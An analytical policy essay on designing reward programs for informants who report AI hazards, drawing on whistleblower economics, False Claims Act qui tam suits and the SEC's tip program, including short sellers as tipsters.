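A court that demands stronger evidence convicts fewer innocent firms but acquits more guilty ones. The standard of proof also affects who files reports. Suppose a regulator pays informants $3 million for each report it upholds and fines them $1.5 million for each one it rejects. If it upholds 60% of true reports and 40% of false ones, informants can expect to make money on either kind, so they file both. If it demands more evidence and upholds only 30% of true reports and 20% of false ones, they can expect to lose money on either kind, so they file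 neither. If it instead gets better at telling true reports from false ones, and upholds 60% of true reports and 20% of false ones, they file only the true ones.

The model excludes courts that reject more than half of true reports. An AI regulator with untested methods could easily do so, especially when the alleged hazard is a capability with no agreed measure.

Imprecise courts also weaken the incentive to obey the law. Suppose the fine is $100 million and the regulator upholds 60% of true reports and 40% of false ones. If informants accuse everyone, a developer expects to pay $60 million if it breaks the rules and $40 million if it follows them. Compliance saves only $20 million, so a developer will break any rule that costs more than that to follow. If informants accused only guilty developers, compliance would save $60 million. Writing for VoxEU, the three economists advise countries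 with imprecise courts and weak administration to avoid reward programs altogether.

For AI, this is a reason to begin with allegations that a regulator can judge accurately. It is much easier to establish whether a developer ran a required evaluation than whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, finds that as false reports become more of a risk, the best reward first rises and then drops to zero. When false reports sometimes succeed, obeying the law protects a firm less, so the reward must rise to make real violations more likely to come to light. Eventually, a reward large enough to deter violations would probably produce false reports too, and it becomes better to offer nothing and accept that firms will break the law.

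According to Givati, the best reward also rises and then drops to zero as whistleblowers stand to lose more by reporting. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati 2017) summarises a later model in which minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones. Minor violations carry smaller fines, so deterring them requires a higher chance of detection.

The two approaches differ mainly in how they treat penalties. Givati's main model relies on the reward alone and considers a penalty for failed reports only as an extension. Buccirossi and colleagues can keep a large reward by raising the penalty with it. Givati's solution of paying nothing works only if the reward is the motive for lying, so it wouldn't stop the rival making the false report in the invented case, which profits from its competitor's losses.

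Large rewards may also lead companies to share less information. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which managers stop telling employees about defects once the reward for reporting them is too large. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot, 2024) considers employers that avoid hiring productive workers for fear of being reported. A developer might similarly tell its cloud partners and customers less if they could earn large rewards by reporting what they learn.

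### Honest reporters who are unsure

Penalties for rejected reports also deter people who report in good faith but might be wrong, or might be right and unable to prove it. Suppose an engineer at a cloud company sees alarming traffic from a lab's servers and thinks a report has a 30% chance of success. With the original penalty of $0.5 million and no commercial gain, the engineer expects to come out $0.45 million ahead. With the $2.2 million penalty that deters a rival from filing a false report, the engineer expects to lose $0.74 million and says nothing. Most people would stay silent even at better odds, because a penalty that size would bankrupt them. This is a serious objection to large penalties, because early warnings of a new kind of hazard are nearly always uncertain.

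The best response is to punish informants for lying rather than for bringing cases that fail. In a fuller version of their model, Buccirossi and colleagues add a second trial to decide whether an informant whose case failed had fabricated it. Suppose this trial convicts 60% of liars and 5% of honest informants. The penalty must then exceed about $3.6 million to deter the rival from filing a false report, but the honest engineer's expected penalty is only about $0.13 million, so reporting is still worthwhile. The EU's whistleblower directive similarly requires member states to penalise only those who knowingly report false information.

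This reply depends on proving that somebody lied. If the second trial caught only 10% of liars, the penalty would have to exceed $21 million. A penalty for lying also does little to prevent wishful thinking. Buccirossi and colleagues quote Amanda Rose, who thinks that perjury rules and the need for a successful case are enough to prevent outright fabrication, but that a large bounty could lead people to "view honest conduct as suspicious". The prospect of a competitor's downfall could have the same effect on a rival's staff, who would not be committing perjury if they were sincerely wrong.

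### Which acts are costly signals?

AI policy researchers have used the idea of costly signals mainly to assess promises. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defined them in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) as statements or actions for which the sender will incur a cost if it backs down or breaks its word. It listed four kinds: commitments that tie the sender's hands, costs sunk at the start, costs incurred in later instalments, and upfront costs that the sender can recover over time. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) had tested all four in experiments. Each could increase credibility when the costs were high, and recoverable costs could do so even when they were low.

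Officials do respond to such signals, though a signal can persuade them without being reliable. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports an experiment in which both tied hands and sunk costs affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a leader's resolve.

Two events in 2026 show how a signal's meaning depends on what the sender gave up. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April Anthropic published a 244-page account of its Claude Mythos Preview model but withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities. Giving up sales made the company's concern more credible, although the announcement also advertised the model's capabilities. In June, a US directive ordered federal agencies to drop AI suppliers that limit official use of their products, according to Chatham House's *The US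 government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A developer that loses a contract because it keeps such limits shows that it is committed to them, but this is weak evidence that the limits are needed.

A hazard report is a claim of fact, so the test for anything an informant does to back it up is whether doing it would cost them more if the hazard weren't real.

**Swearing under penalty of perjury** passes this test best. It places almost no burden on a truthful informant, and most whistleblower programs already require it, according to Buccirossi and colleagues. It is especially useful for rivals and for companies harmed by another's AI, whose claims a regulator has most reason to doubt. The oath should cover specific facts, such as how many times someone ran a test and how many times the model failed. An oath adds little to an opinion that a model is dangerous,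 because nobody could prove the informant didn't believe it. A company should also have a named employee with first-hand knowledge swear to the facts, since otherwise everyone involved can say they relied on someone else.

**Giving up a profitable contract** is a good signal if the hazard would hurt the company that leaves. Suppose a cloud partner earns $10 million from hosting a lab, but would face $8 million in liability if the hazard were real. Leaving costs it $2 million if the hazard is real and $10 million if it isn't. If the harm would fall entirely on the public, leaving costs $10 million either way, which shows conviction or conscience but doesn't meet Spence's condition. The regulator should also check what the partner lost, which may be very little if other customers are waiting for the same machines. A downstream provider that was already planning to switch to a cheaper model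 may also have lost very little.

**Reporting against one's own shareholding** is strong evidence, mainly because it removes the usual motive for lying. Say a report would reduce the value of an investor's stake by $10 million. If the hazard is real and has a 50% chance of coming out later and costing the investor $20 million, the expected loss from staying silent is also $10 million, so the investor expects to lose no more by reporting. If the hazard isn't real, reporting it loses the investor $10 million, at least until the regulator clears the lab and the price recovers. But an investor that has hedged its shares, or owns more of a competitor, may lose nothing by reporting.

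**Holding a short position** shows that an investor expects the share price to fall, but not that the investor believes in the hazard. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Suppose a fund sells $20 million of borrowed shares in an AI developer, then makes an accusation that pushes the price down by 15%. If it buys the shares back within a week, it makes $3 million whether or not the accusation is true. Spence noted that a signal can be informative about one quality and not another, because its cost may vary with only one of them. The cost of a short position varies with the share price, and a real hazard whose victims are all outside the company may never affect that price.

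The fund's short position would be better evidence if the fund committed to holding it until the regulator reached a finding. If the price fell by 30% when the regulator upheld the report and recovered fully when it didn't, the fund would make $6 million from a true accusation and lose its borrowing fees on a false one. Even this would show only that the fund believed its own evidence, or at least expected the regulator to believe it.

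**Risking a countersuit** can be a strong signal, because truth is usually a defence to a defamation claim. Suppose defending a suit costs $1 million and losing it costs a further $10 million. If an informant has a 30% chance of losing over a false accusation and a 2% chance over a true one, its expected costs are $4 million for the false accusation and $1.2 million for the true one. But $1 million in legal fees could silence a truthful engineer or small company and barely affect a large rival. The law also often shields statements made to an authority from such suits, so a confidential complaint may carry little of this risk. An informant takes on more risk by repeating the accusation in public under its own name. A short seller also makes its money by publishing, so the regulator has to weigh the extra legal risk against the extra profit.

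## Do financial rewards lower the quality of tips?

In theory, a large reward can attract false reports as well as true ones. The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the federal government, offers the best evidence of what happens in practice. A private person or company with evidence of such a fraud, including a competitor of the accused, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Lawyers call this a *qui tam suit* and whoever brings it the *relator*.

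Studies of these suits mostly suggest that rewards bring in more reports without lowering their quality. But the Act also includes filters against opportunists, so the evidence is about rewards combined with those filters, not rewards alone.

### How a qui tam suit works

The relator files a complaint with a federal court under seal, so neither the public nor the accused company knows about it. The relator also gives the government a copy and a written account of substantially all their important evidence. The government has at least 60 days to investigate, and courts can extend this period for good cause. Many investigations last for years.

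The government can then "intervene", which means taking over the suit, or decline and let the relator continue alone. If it declines, it can still intervene later if it shows good cause, and it can then ask the court to dismiss the suit even if the relator objects. The Supreme Court has told judges to grant such requests in "all but the most exceptional cases", according to the appeal court opinion in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026).

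A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each violation. The relator normally receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government intervened and 25% to 30% if it didn't. If false bills cost the government $10 million, the tripled damages are $30 million. The relator's share of that would normally be $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government intervened and $7.5 million to $9 million if it didn't.

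The seal also limits what a rival can gain from a false alarm, because customers and investors don't hear the accusation until the court lifts the seal.

### The filters on opportunists

The *public disclosure bar* prevents people from suing over a fraud they have only read about in the newspaper. A court must dismiss a suit if substantially the same allegations are already public through the news media, a federal report or investigation, or certain federal proceedings, unless the government opposes dismissal.

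The bar has an exception for an *original source*. A relator qualifies if they told the government before the information became public, or if they have independent knowledge that materially adds to what is public and gave it to the government before suing. If an AI reward scheme copied this rule, an engineer who saw a lab's servers behaving abnormally would easily qualify. A short seller whose report mostly rearranged information from published documents might not, even if nobody else had noticed what it meant.

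Under the *first-to-file rule*, while one relator's suit is pending, no other private party can bring a related suit based on the same facts. This stops latecomers from claiming a share, but it also gives a second witness less reason to come forward when the government might want one.

Relators must also plead fraud *with particularity*, which means setting out who did what, when, where and how. This requirement removes many speculative suits, but it also removes correct suspicions from people without access to the documents, so it selects for inside knowledge at least as much as for truth.

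Finally, a court can order a relator who continues alone and loses to pay the company's reasonable legal fees, but only if the claim was clearly frivolous, clearly vexatious or primarily intended to harass. An honest relator who loses pays only their own costs, so the Act comes close to the principle of punishing abuse instead of failure.

### What the suits bring in

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 980 a year earlier. That is a record, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The figures below come from the department's *Fraud Statistics*.

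| | Fiscal year 2025 | October 1986 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New qui tam suits | 1,297 | 18,253 |
| Settlements and judgments where the government intervened or otherwise pursued the case | $3.05 billion | $53.11 billion |
| Settlements and judgments where it declined | $2.29 billion | $7.86 billion |
| Relators' awards where it intervened or otherwise pursued the case | $286 million | $8.60 billion |
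| Relators' awards where it declined | $44 million | $1.37 billion |

Suits that the government declined to join produced 13% of the money over the whole period, but 43% in 2025. The higher share might suggest that relators had become much better at winning alone, or that the government had begun turning away good cases.

A few very large verdicts are the more likely explanation. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about $2.8 billion of the year's health-care total to three verdicts still on appeal. Even TAF, the relators' advocacy group, warns in *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* that the government has yet to collect some of the money, including a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen. The size of the awards also supports this explanation. At 25% of $2.29 billion, relators who pursued cases without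 the government would have been due about $570 million, but the department pays awards only on money it has collected, and they received $44 million.

The rise in filings is also hard to interpret. New suits about health programs rose from 348 in 2023 to 458 in 2025, and defence suits stayed at about 40. Suits in all other areas rose from 324 to 798. Speculators may have started using the Act, but the government has also been encouraging cases in new areas, such as evasion of customs duties. Most of these suits are too recent to have succeeded or failed.

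The fullest source on success rates is the work of David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, who assembled more than 4,000 unsealed suits for two articles, *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (2012) and *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2013). The government intervened in about a quarter of the suits. About nine in ten of those ended with a payment, compared with about one in ten of the rest.

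These figures imply that about 30% of all qui tam suits led to a payment. They also show how well the government's decision to join a suit predicts success. Out of 1,000 suits, 300 succeed, and the government joins 225 of those and 25 of the 700 that fail. The government is therefore about 21 times as likely to join a suit that succeeds as one that fails, and only about a quarter as likely to decline it.

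A likelihood ratio of 21 would be excellent for a quick official screening, but this one is partly circular because the government's decision to join a suit affects whether the suit succeeds. Government lawyers bring investigators, money and the threat of further trouble, which makes companies more willing to settle. Some good suits fail without that help. Payment is also an imperfect measure of whether a claim is true, since a company may settle a weak claim to avoid the expense of a trial, and a true claim may fail on a legal technicality.

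Critics of the Act worry most about repeat filers, the relators and law firms that might file many suits in the hope that a few pay. Engstrom found that law firms with experience of these cases tended to get better results than newcomers. That doesn't look like bulk filing of bad suits, although good firms may just attract better clients. Either way, a regulator can check a repeat filer's track record.

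### Do larger rewards attract worse reports?

A 30% success rate can't show whether rewards make reports worse, because nobody knows what the rate for the same suits would be without rewards. Researchers have looked for a comparison in two ways.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, compared industries. They started with 2,171 securities class actions (suits by shareholders who claim that a company misled them) from 1996 to 2004. They kept only suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped those that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They also removed a few that didn't look like fraud, which left 216 cases. For each, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had first exposed the problem.

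Somebody other than the company's management exposed 152 cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, short sellers 14.5%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors 10.5%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator, exposed 7%, shareholders 3%, and banks none.

Dyck and colleagues then looked at health care, where employees can often bring qui tam suits because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry were. The three settled qui tam suits in the sample paid the people who brought them $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

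However, the sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers, and the percentages imply that fewer than ten of them were in health care. Health care also differs from other industries in ways that are hard to measure. For example, its employees may feel more strongly about a fraud that affects patients. The result is good evidence that rewards can persuade insiders to talk, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

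The study is weaker evidence on the quality of reports than its reputation suggests. Dyck and colleagues tested whether rewards produced more frivolous suits by comparing the share that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. This share was lower in health care than in other industries. But they counted shareholder class actions, not the qui tam suits that the rewards might have encouraged. If health-care employees had filed hundreds of baseless qui tam suits that never led to a shareholder suit, the test wouldn't have detected them.

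*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined how stronger financial incentives affected qui tam suits. Federal appeal courts in different parts of the country have interpreted the Act differently, and the study used rulings that made suits more financially attractive to relators. When the incentive became stronger, relators filed more suits, the government spent longer investigating them and intervened in a larger percentage, and a larger percentage settled.

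If the extra money had mainly attracted speculators, these percentages should have fallen. Suppose the government joined 25 of 100 suits before a favourable ruling and 35 of 130 after it. It would have joined ten more suits while receiving 30 more, so the additional suits would be at least as good on average as the old ones.

This is the strongest evidence that rewards needn't lower quality, but the increase in settlements could reflect more favourable law as well as better reports, because a ruling that helps relators may also make companies readier to settle a suit of any given quality. The increase in interventions is harder to explain this way, because government lawyers have limited time and don't share in the reward. Longer investigations could mean that the suits deserved more attention, or just that the government had more of them to handle.

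Neither study separates companies from individuals. Most relators are people, such as nurses and billing clerks, who risked their careers by reporting the company they worked for, so the results may not hold for a rival developer.

### What thirty famous whistleblowers can't show

Beri and Baker (2026) wrote *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to help governments design a reward program for AI whistleblowers. They randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and they recorded 58 facts about each, including the whistleblower's apparent motives.

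At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and 27% a financial one, even though rewards were rarely available. At least 90% were employees of the organisation they reported, and between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker recommend an AI office that pays whistleblowers a percentage of the resulting sanction, perhaps 10% to 30%, protects them, and lets them report anonymously.

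They acknowledge that their sample is small, favours famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. The last limit matters most here. To judge whether a financial motive makes a report less credible, a regulator needs to know how common that motive is among people whose reports are false. If it is 27%, as in this sample, the motive is irrelevant. If it is 80%, a report from someone with a financial motive deserves only about a third of the weight it would otherwise get. The sample contains no false reports, so it can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

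Such a sample also can't show whether rewards would have changed anyone's decision, because it leaves out the people who knew something and kept quiet, although Beri and Baker did look for information about silent colleagues. Moral motives could also be overrepresented, because journalists are more likely to celebrate someone who acted on principle. Beri and Baker checked several accounts of each case to try to reduce this bias. They also cite an earlier study of qui tam relators in the pharmaceutical industry, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Those relators stood to receive large rewards, so people can evidently act on moral motives even when they could be paid for reporting.

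Only two people in the sample were certainly outsiders: Harry Markopolos, who warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and the environmental campaigner Erin Brockovich. Markopolos's case is the closest in the sample to a rival's complaint, because he first studied Madoff's returns when his employer wanted a competing product.

### When the relator is a rival

A competitor used the Act successfully in *Island Industries v. Sigma*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in June 2025. Both companies sold welded outlets, which are steel fittings that connect pipes in fire sprinkler systems. Sigma imported its fittings from China and told customs officials that they weren't subject to the 182.9% antidumping duty that the United States charges on certain Chinese pipe fittings.

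Island sued on the government's behalf. The government declined to take over the case, but a jury found for Island, and the trial court ordered Sigma to pay about $26 million. The Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment.

Island could suspect Sigma without a source inside the company, because a firm in the same trade could recognise the product, find out where it came from and work out which duty should apply. The case depended largely on records that Island hadn't created. Sigma's customs declarations described the fittings as steel couplings, though it sold them as welded outlets. The Commerce Department had also ruled decades earlier that a similar product was subject to the duty.

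Island had two reasons to sue. Its share of 25% to 30% would be between $6.5 million and $7.8 million. It would also benefit if Sigma, its competitor, had to pay the duty, since a fitting with an import value of $10 would then cost Sigma more than $28. A regulator that looked only at Island's motives would have had good reason to be suspicious.

But the motives had little bearing on whether Sigma owed the money. A court could read the declarations, and the Commerce Department could decide whether the duty applied to the fittings, as it eventually did. A false accusation would probably have failed at that point, after costing Island years of legal fees. The case also shows that a government's refusal to intervene doesn't mean the relator is wrong. But a case that the rival won can't show how often rivals are right.

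### Could the courts abolish these suits?

Opponents argue that the Constitution doesn't allow private people to enforce the law for the government. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer of defrauding Medicare, the public health insurance program. The judge reasoned that a private person who sues on the government's behalf exercises the power of a federal officer without being appointed as the Constitution requires.

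On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed that decision and revived the suit. It held that relators aren't officers because they don't hold a continuing position. A relator's role lasts for one case, can't pass to a successor, and pays only if the case succeeds. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the argument that relators are officers.

The court left the trial judge to consider two further objections, that the president has too little control over relators and that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. According to Sievert, Harris and colleagues (2026), the deadline for seeking a rehearing was 16 October and the deadline for seeking Supreme Court review was 30 November. There seems to be no report that the defendants sought either.

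The Supreme Court may still consider whether qui tam suits are constitutional. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) notes that Justice Thomas has seen "substantial arguments" against them, and that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett have also raised the issue. Another appeals court has sent a parallel case to a mediator without ruling on its merits, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge* (2026).

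A legislature that wanted to reward AI informants could avoid this dispute by having an agency pay them, as the SEC pays whistleblowers. The agency would decide whether to bring a case, so no private person would act for the government. The disadvantage is that an informant like Island couldn't continue a case that the agency no longer wanted to pursue.

### From fraud to hazards

The evidence from fraud suits applies most directly when an AI company sells to the government. The Justice Department already uses the False Claims Act against contractors that knowingly breach cybersecurity requirements. If a lab told a federal customer that it had completed a required safety test when it had not, a private party suing under the Act could point to a payment, a requirement and a false statement. Courts know how to judge such a claim, and a rival might be able to prove it.

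Many of the most serious hazards don't fit this pattern. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may not have cost the government anything, so there would be no money for the informant to share. A regulator could pay a percentage of fines instead, as Beri and Baker suggest, but the reward might be smallest for the most useful warnings. If a regulator fined a lab $1 million for skipping a test and the lab corrected the problem before anyone was hurt, a 20% award would be $200,000.

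Fraud law can also distort safety concerns when it is the only way to get paid for reporting them. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company running some of the trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported concerns about how the sites were run to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day. To bring a qui tam suit, she had to turn these concerns into a claim that false trial data had led the government to buy the vaccine.

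The government first declined to intervene in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, then intervened to end the suit. It argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in an opinion by Judge Willett (2026). The court decided whether the government could stop the suit, not whether the trial sites were safe. An AI informant could face the same outcome if the government was a major customer of the accused lab.

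The larger difficulty is the lack of an agreed standard. An official body could settle whether Sigma owed the duty. No comparable body can yet settle how much help with a weapon makes a model too dangerous to release, or what chance of losing control of an AI agent is acceptable. Two honest experts could examine the same test results and disagree. Whoever ran a program that paid for "true" hazard reports would therefore have to decide what counted as true, and informants would learn to tailor their reports to that definition.

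Some of the Act's filters would also work badly for hazards. The particularity rule requires an informant to state who did what and when, which is rarely possible for something that hasn't happened yet. The public disclosure bar would deny a reward to an outsider who found a serious danger by studying a lab's published test results, although a regulator should want such people to look. The filters suit breaches that can be clearly established, such as skipped tests or altered logs. Four decades of fraud suits offer almost no guide to how often a paid informant would be right about a model that is dangerous even though its developer has broken no rule.

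## What have regulators learned from tipsters who also trade on their tips?

A short seller can profit on the day an accusation becomes public and can also apply to the SEC for a reward, whereas a relator in a fraud suit earns nothing until the accused company pays. Accounting Today's *Short sellers become SEC tipsters for cash* describes the practice as widespread and lists the prominent short sellers Nate Anderson, Kyle Bass and Carson Block among the tipsters. If AI developers list their shares, their regulators will also receive tips from short sellers.

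The SEC's experience suggests that an informant's trades are a poor guide to whether the accusation is true. Some short sellers have exposed serious misconduct years before the authorities acted, while others have misled investors, sometimes about companies that were in fact hiding problems.

### How the SEC program works

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in 2010, after the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. To qualify for a reward, a tipster files a form and declares under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. They can stay anonymous if a lawyer files for them. Only individuals can claim a reward, so a fund or a rival company can't, but its manager or analyst can.

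The reward is between 10% and 30% of the money the SEC collects, if its action results in sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), claimants normally get the full 30% if that would be no more than $5 million and nothing they did counts against them. Otherwise, the percentage depends on factors such as how significant the information was and how much the tipster helped investigators. The SEC cut eight awards in 2025 because the tipster had waited too long to report. A short seller who delays reporting evidence while building a position could therefore receive a smaller award.

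Outsiders can qualify under the SEC's rule through "independent analysis". They may work entirely from public information, as long as their analysis reveals something the public doesn't generally know. For example, an analyst could qualify by comparing a company's accounts with its filings in another country. The False Claims Act's public disclosure bar might exclude the same person, so the SEC's rule would be the better model for AI.

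### What the tip counts and denial rates measure

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025 and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. The number of tips has risen quickly, but two people sent a large share of them. The figures below come from the SEC's report and from Law360's *Evaluating the SEC’s Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025).

| Fiscal year | All tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
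|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | More than 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The total number of tips rose by 36% between 2023 and 2024 because two people sent more of them, while the number from everyone else fell slightly. An AI regulator should count informants as well as reports, because otherwise it could mistake repeated reports from a few people for many new hazards.

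The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. This rule protects the staff who assess award claims, but it doesn't stop somebody from sending thousands of tips without ever asking to be paid.

The SEC denies most claims for whistleblower awards. Law360 found that denials made up about 58% of its final orders in 2022, 75% in 2023, 67% in 2024 and 83% in 2025 up to early September. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards later resumed, but Wang (2026) reports in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* that they were smaller on average than ever before.

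The denial rate of about four in five covers claims for awards, which people make after the SEC has already won a case, so it doesn't measure the share of tips that are bad. If ten people claim credit for one successful case and the SEC pays one of them, the denial rate is 90%, however many of the ten told the truth. A false tip that leads nowhere usually produces no claim, so it doesn't affect the rate.

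The SEC also denies claims for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A tipster gets nothing if investigators had already asked them about the matter, or if the staff never used their information. A useful tip also earns nothing if the case never results in sanctions above $1 million, as the law professor Alexander Platt (2023) notes in *Going Dark(er)*. The SEC can also reverse a denial. The hedge fund Greenlight Capital told Institutional Investor that the SEC first denied it an award over the property company St. Joe, then granted one on appeal.

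To measure the quality of tips, a regulator would have to investigate a sample of all those it received, far enough to judge each one, and compare the results for different kinds of informant. The SEC publishes nothing like this. Platt points out that it doesn't compare successful and unsuccessful tips by the informant's relationship to the company or the evidence supplied. It also doesn't disclose how many award recipients had bet against the company they reported. After fifteen years and more than 100,000 tips, the public can't tell whether short sellers' tips are better or worse than employees'.

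### How much of the money goes to short sellers?

Platt's later article, *The Shortseller Enrichment Commission* (2024), argues that short sellers have taken part in the program "actively and effectively", by filing tips themselves and by working with insiders who file them. He calls this an undercover outsourcing program, in which the SEC pays private professionals for work its own staff used to do.

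Press accounts of this research often fail to distinguish short sellers from other outside tipsters. Institutional Investor first reports that the SEC has paid nearly $300 million to short sellers "and other 'outsider' tipsters", but then attributes more than a third of all awards, and about 40% of the money, to short sellers alone. Corso (2024), in *SEC Urged To Rethink Whistleblower Awards To Short-Sellers*, more carefully describes the recipients as corporate outsiders, including short sellers.

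The larger shares almost certainly refer to all outsiders. The SEC's annual reports used to divide award recipients into insiders and outsiders, and outsiders made up about 40% in fiscal 2021. Outsiders included defrauded investors, people in the same industry, market experts and any short sellers. The SEC stopped publishing this breakdown in 2022. Institutional Investor identified only two awards to known short sellers: $14 million to Carson Block, which is less than 5% of the $300 million, and an undisclosed sum to Greenlight's David Einhorn. The true share for short sellers could therefore be anywhere from modest to large.

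### Would short sellers report anyway?

Platt mainly objects that an award to a short seller is often a windfall. An employee who knows about a fraud can't legally trade on that knowledge, so the award may be their only financial reason to speak. A short seller profits by publishing, and would often have published without an award. The SEC would then be paying for information it could have read for free, and Platt thinks that money would be better spent on the agency's own investigators.

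Short sellers reply that the SEC often doesn't do this work itself, and that their trades are much less profitable than they look. They pay to borrow shares, some expensive investigations find nothing, and a stock's price can rise sharply before it falls. One short seller told Institutional Investor that only about ten people make money this way. Greenlight's spokesman said that awards to short sellers are very rare.

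An award is a windfall if a tipster would have investigated for the trading profit alone. Suppose an investigation costs a fund $1 million. If the fund expects to make $3 million by trading, it will investigate with or without an award. If it expects to make only $800,000, an award with an expected value of $500,000 would lead it to investigate.

The delay before payment supports Platt's view. Block waited more than ten years for his $14 million. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would value a guaranteed $14 million in ten years at about $5.4 million today. Short sellers also gave the SEC useful information before the program existed. Marc Cohodes told Institutional Investor that many frauds his firm had uncovered led to enforcement, and that he had never received an award.

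A short seller profits from a trade if the price falls, but receives an award only if the regulator confirms the accusation. The prospect of an award gives them some reason to collect evidence that would convince an investigator as well as the market. It may also persuade them to hand over documents and answer questions after they have closed the trade.

The argument that awards give traders a windfall is weakest when nobody can easily short the company. An analyst who finds a hazard at a private AI lab may have no trade to make, so an award could be the only payment for the work. Once the lab lists its shares, the analyst could profit by shorting them, and the same award might be a windfall.

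### Focus Media

Block's award came from a report that his firm, Muddy Waters, published in November 2011. In it, the firm accused Focus Media, a Chinese company listed in New York, of exaggerating the size of its network of advertising screens in buildings and of overpaying for acquisitions. Focus Media's shares fell by about 40% in a day. In 2015 the company and its chief executive agreed to pay $55.6 million to settle SEC charges, and in 2022 the SEC awarded Block $14 million, about a quarter of that sum.

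The SEC's charges concerned inaccurate disclosures about the sale of part of a subsidiary to insiders. Muddy Waters had criticised insiders' dealings in that subsidiary, but its claims about the number of screens had received much more attention. The settlement is good evidence that the report deserved an investigation, but it doesn't prove every allegation. A regulator should judge each claim in a long accusation separately.

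Law Street Media's *Whistleblower, or Opportunist* describes how the award also led to a legal fight between Block and a former colleague. A regulator that pays for reports should therefore record at the start who did the research. That record would also help the regulator avoid counting two people who relied on the same work as two independent sources.

A short seller who publishes first might find it harder to collect an award today. Law360 describes a May 2025 order in which the SEC refused to pay joint claimants who had given their information to the press before submitting it to the SEC. The stricter rule is useful for hazards because it encourages informants to warn the regulator before they warn the market. But it could deny payment to someone who published in good faith because the danger seemed urgent.

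### How often are traders' accusations true?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales showed that short sellers can find real frauds, but their sample contained only probable frauds, so it can't show how many honest companies short sellers also accused.

*Responding to Activist Short Sellers* (Brendel and Ryans, 2021) started from the accusations instead, and studied how the accused companies responded and what happened to them afterwards. This approach is better for estimating accuracy, but the later events are hard to interpret. A published accusation can itself cause a lawsuit or an investigation, so neither is independent confirmation. Most of the companies did not reply publicly, perhaps because they had no good answer or because their lawyers had advised them to say nothing.

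*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that when a whistleblower was involved, enforcement began sooner, penalties were higher and prison sentences were longer. But the whistleblowers were employees, and the study covered only cases in which the government had already acted. It suggests that insiders' information is useful in cases with merit, but it can't show how often tips are false. The penalties may also be higher partly because insiders are more likely to report serious frauds.

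The clearest evidence of abuse comes from *Short and Distort* (2020), in which the law professor Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies published between 2010 and 2017. On average, the target's share price fell and then rebounded sharply. After accurate bad news, the price should on average stay down, so a rebound suggests that investors had believed something false or exaggerated. Mitts estimated the total mispricing at more than $20 billion, or about $12 million per attack, and linked the pattern to suspicious options trading.

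He also compared writing styles and found signs that authors abandoned a pseudonym once investors stopped trusting it, then started writing under another. Switching pseudonyms lets an author make false accusations without losing their reputation.

These results apply to pseudonymous authors, not to short sellers who publish under their own names for years. They also describe averages, so some of the accusations may have been accurate. A share price is only a rough test of whether an accusation is true, especially for AI. If investors correctly concluded that a real hazard would cost the developer nothing, the price would recover even though the accusation was true.

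A regulator can prevent this abuse without forbidding anonymity. It can let an informant stay anonymous to the public but require them to send every report through the same lawyer or secure account, so that the regulator can track how accurate their reports have been.

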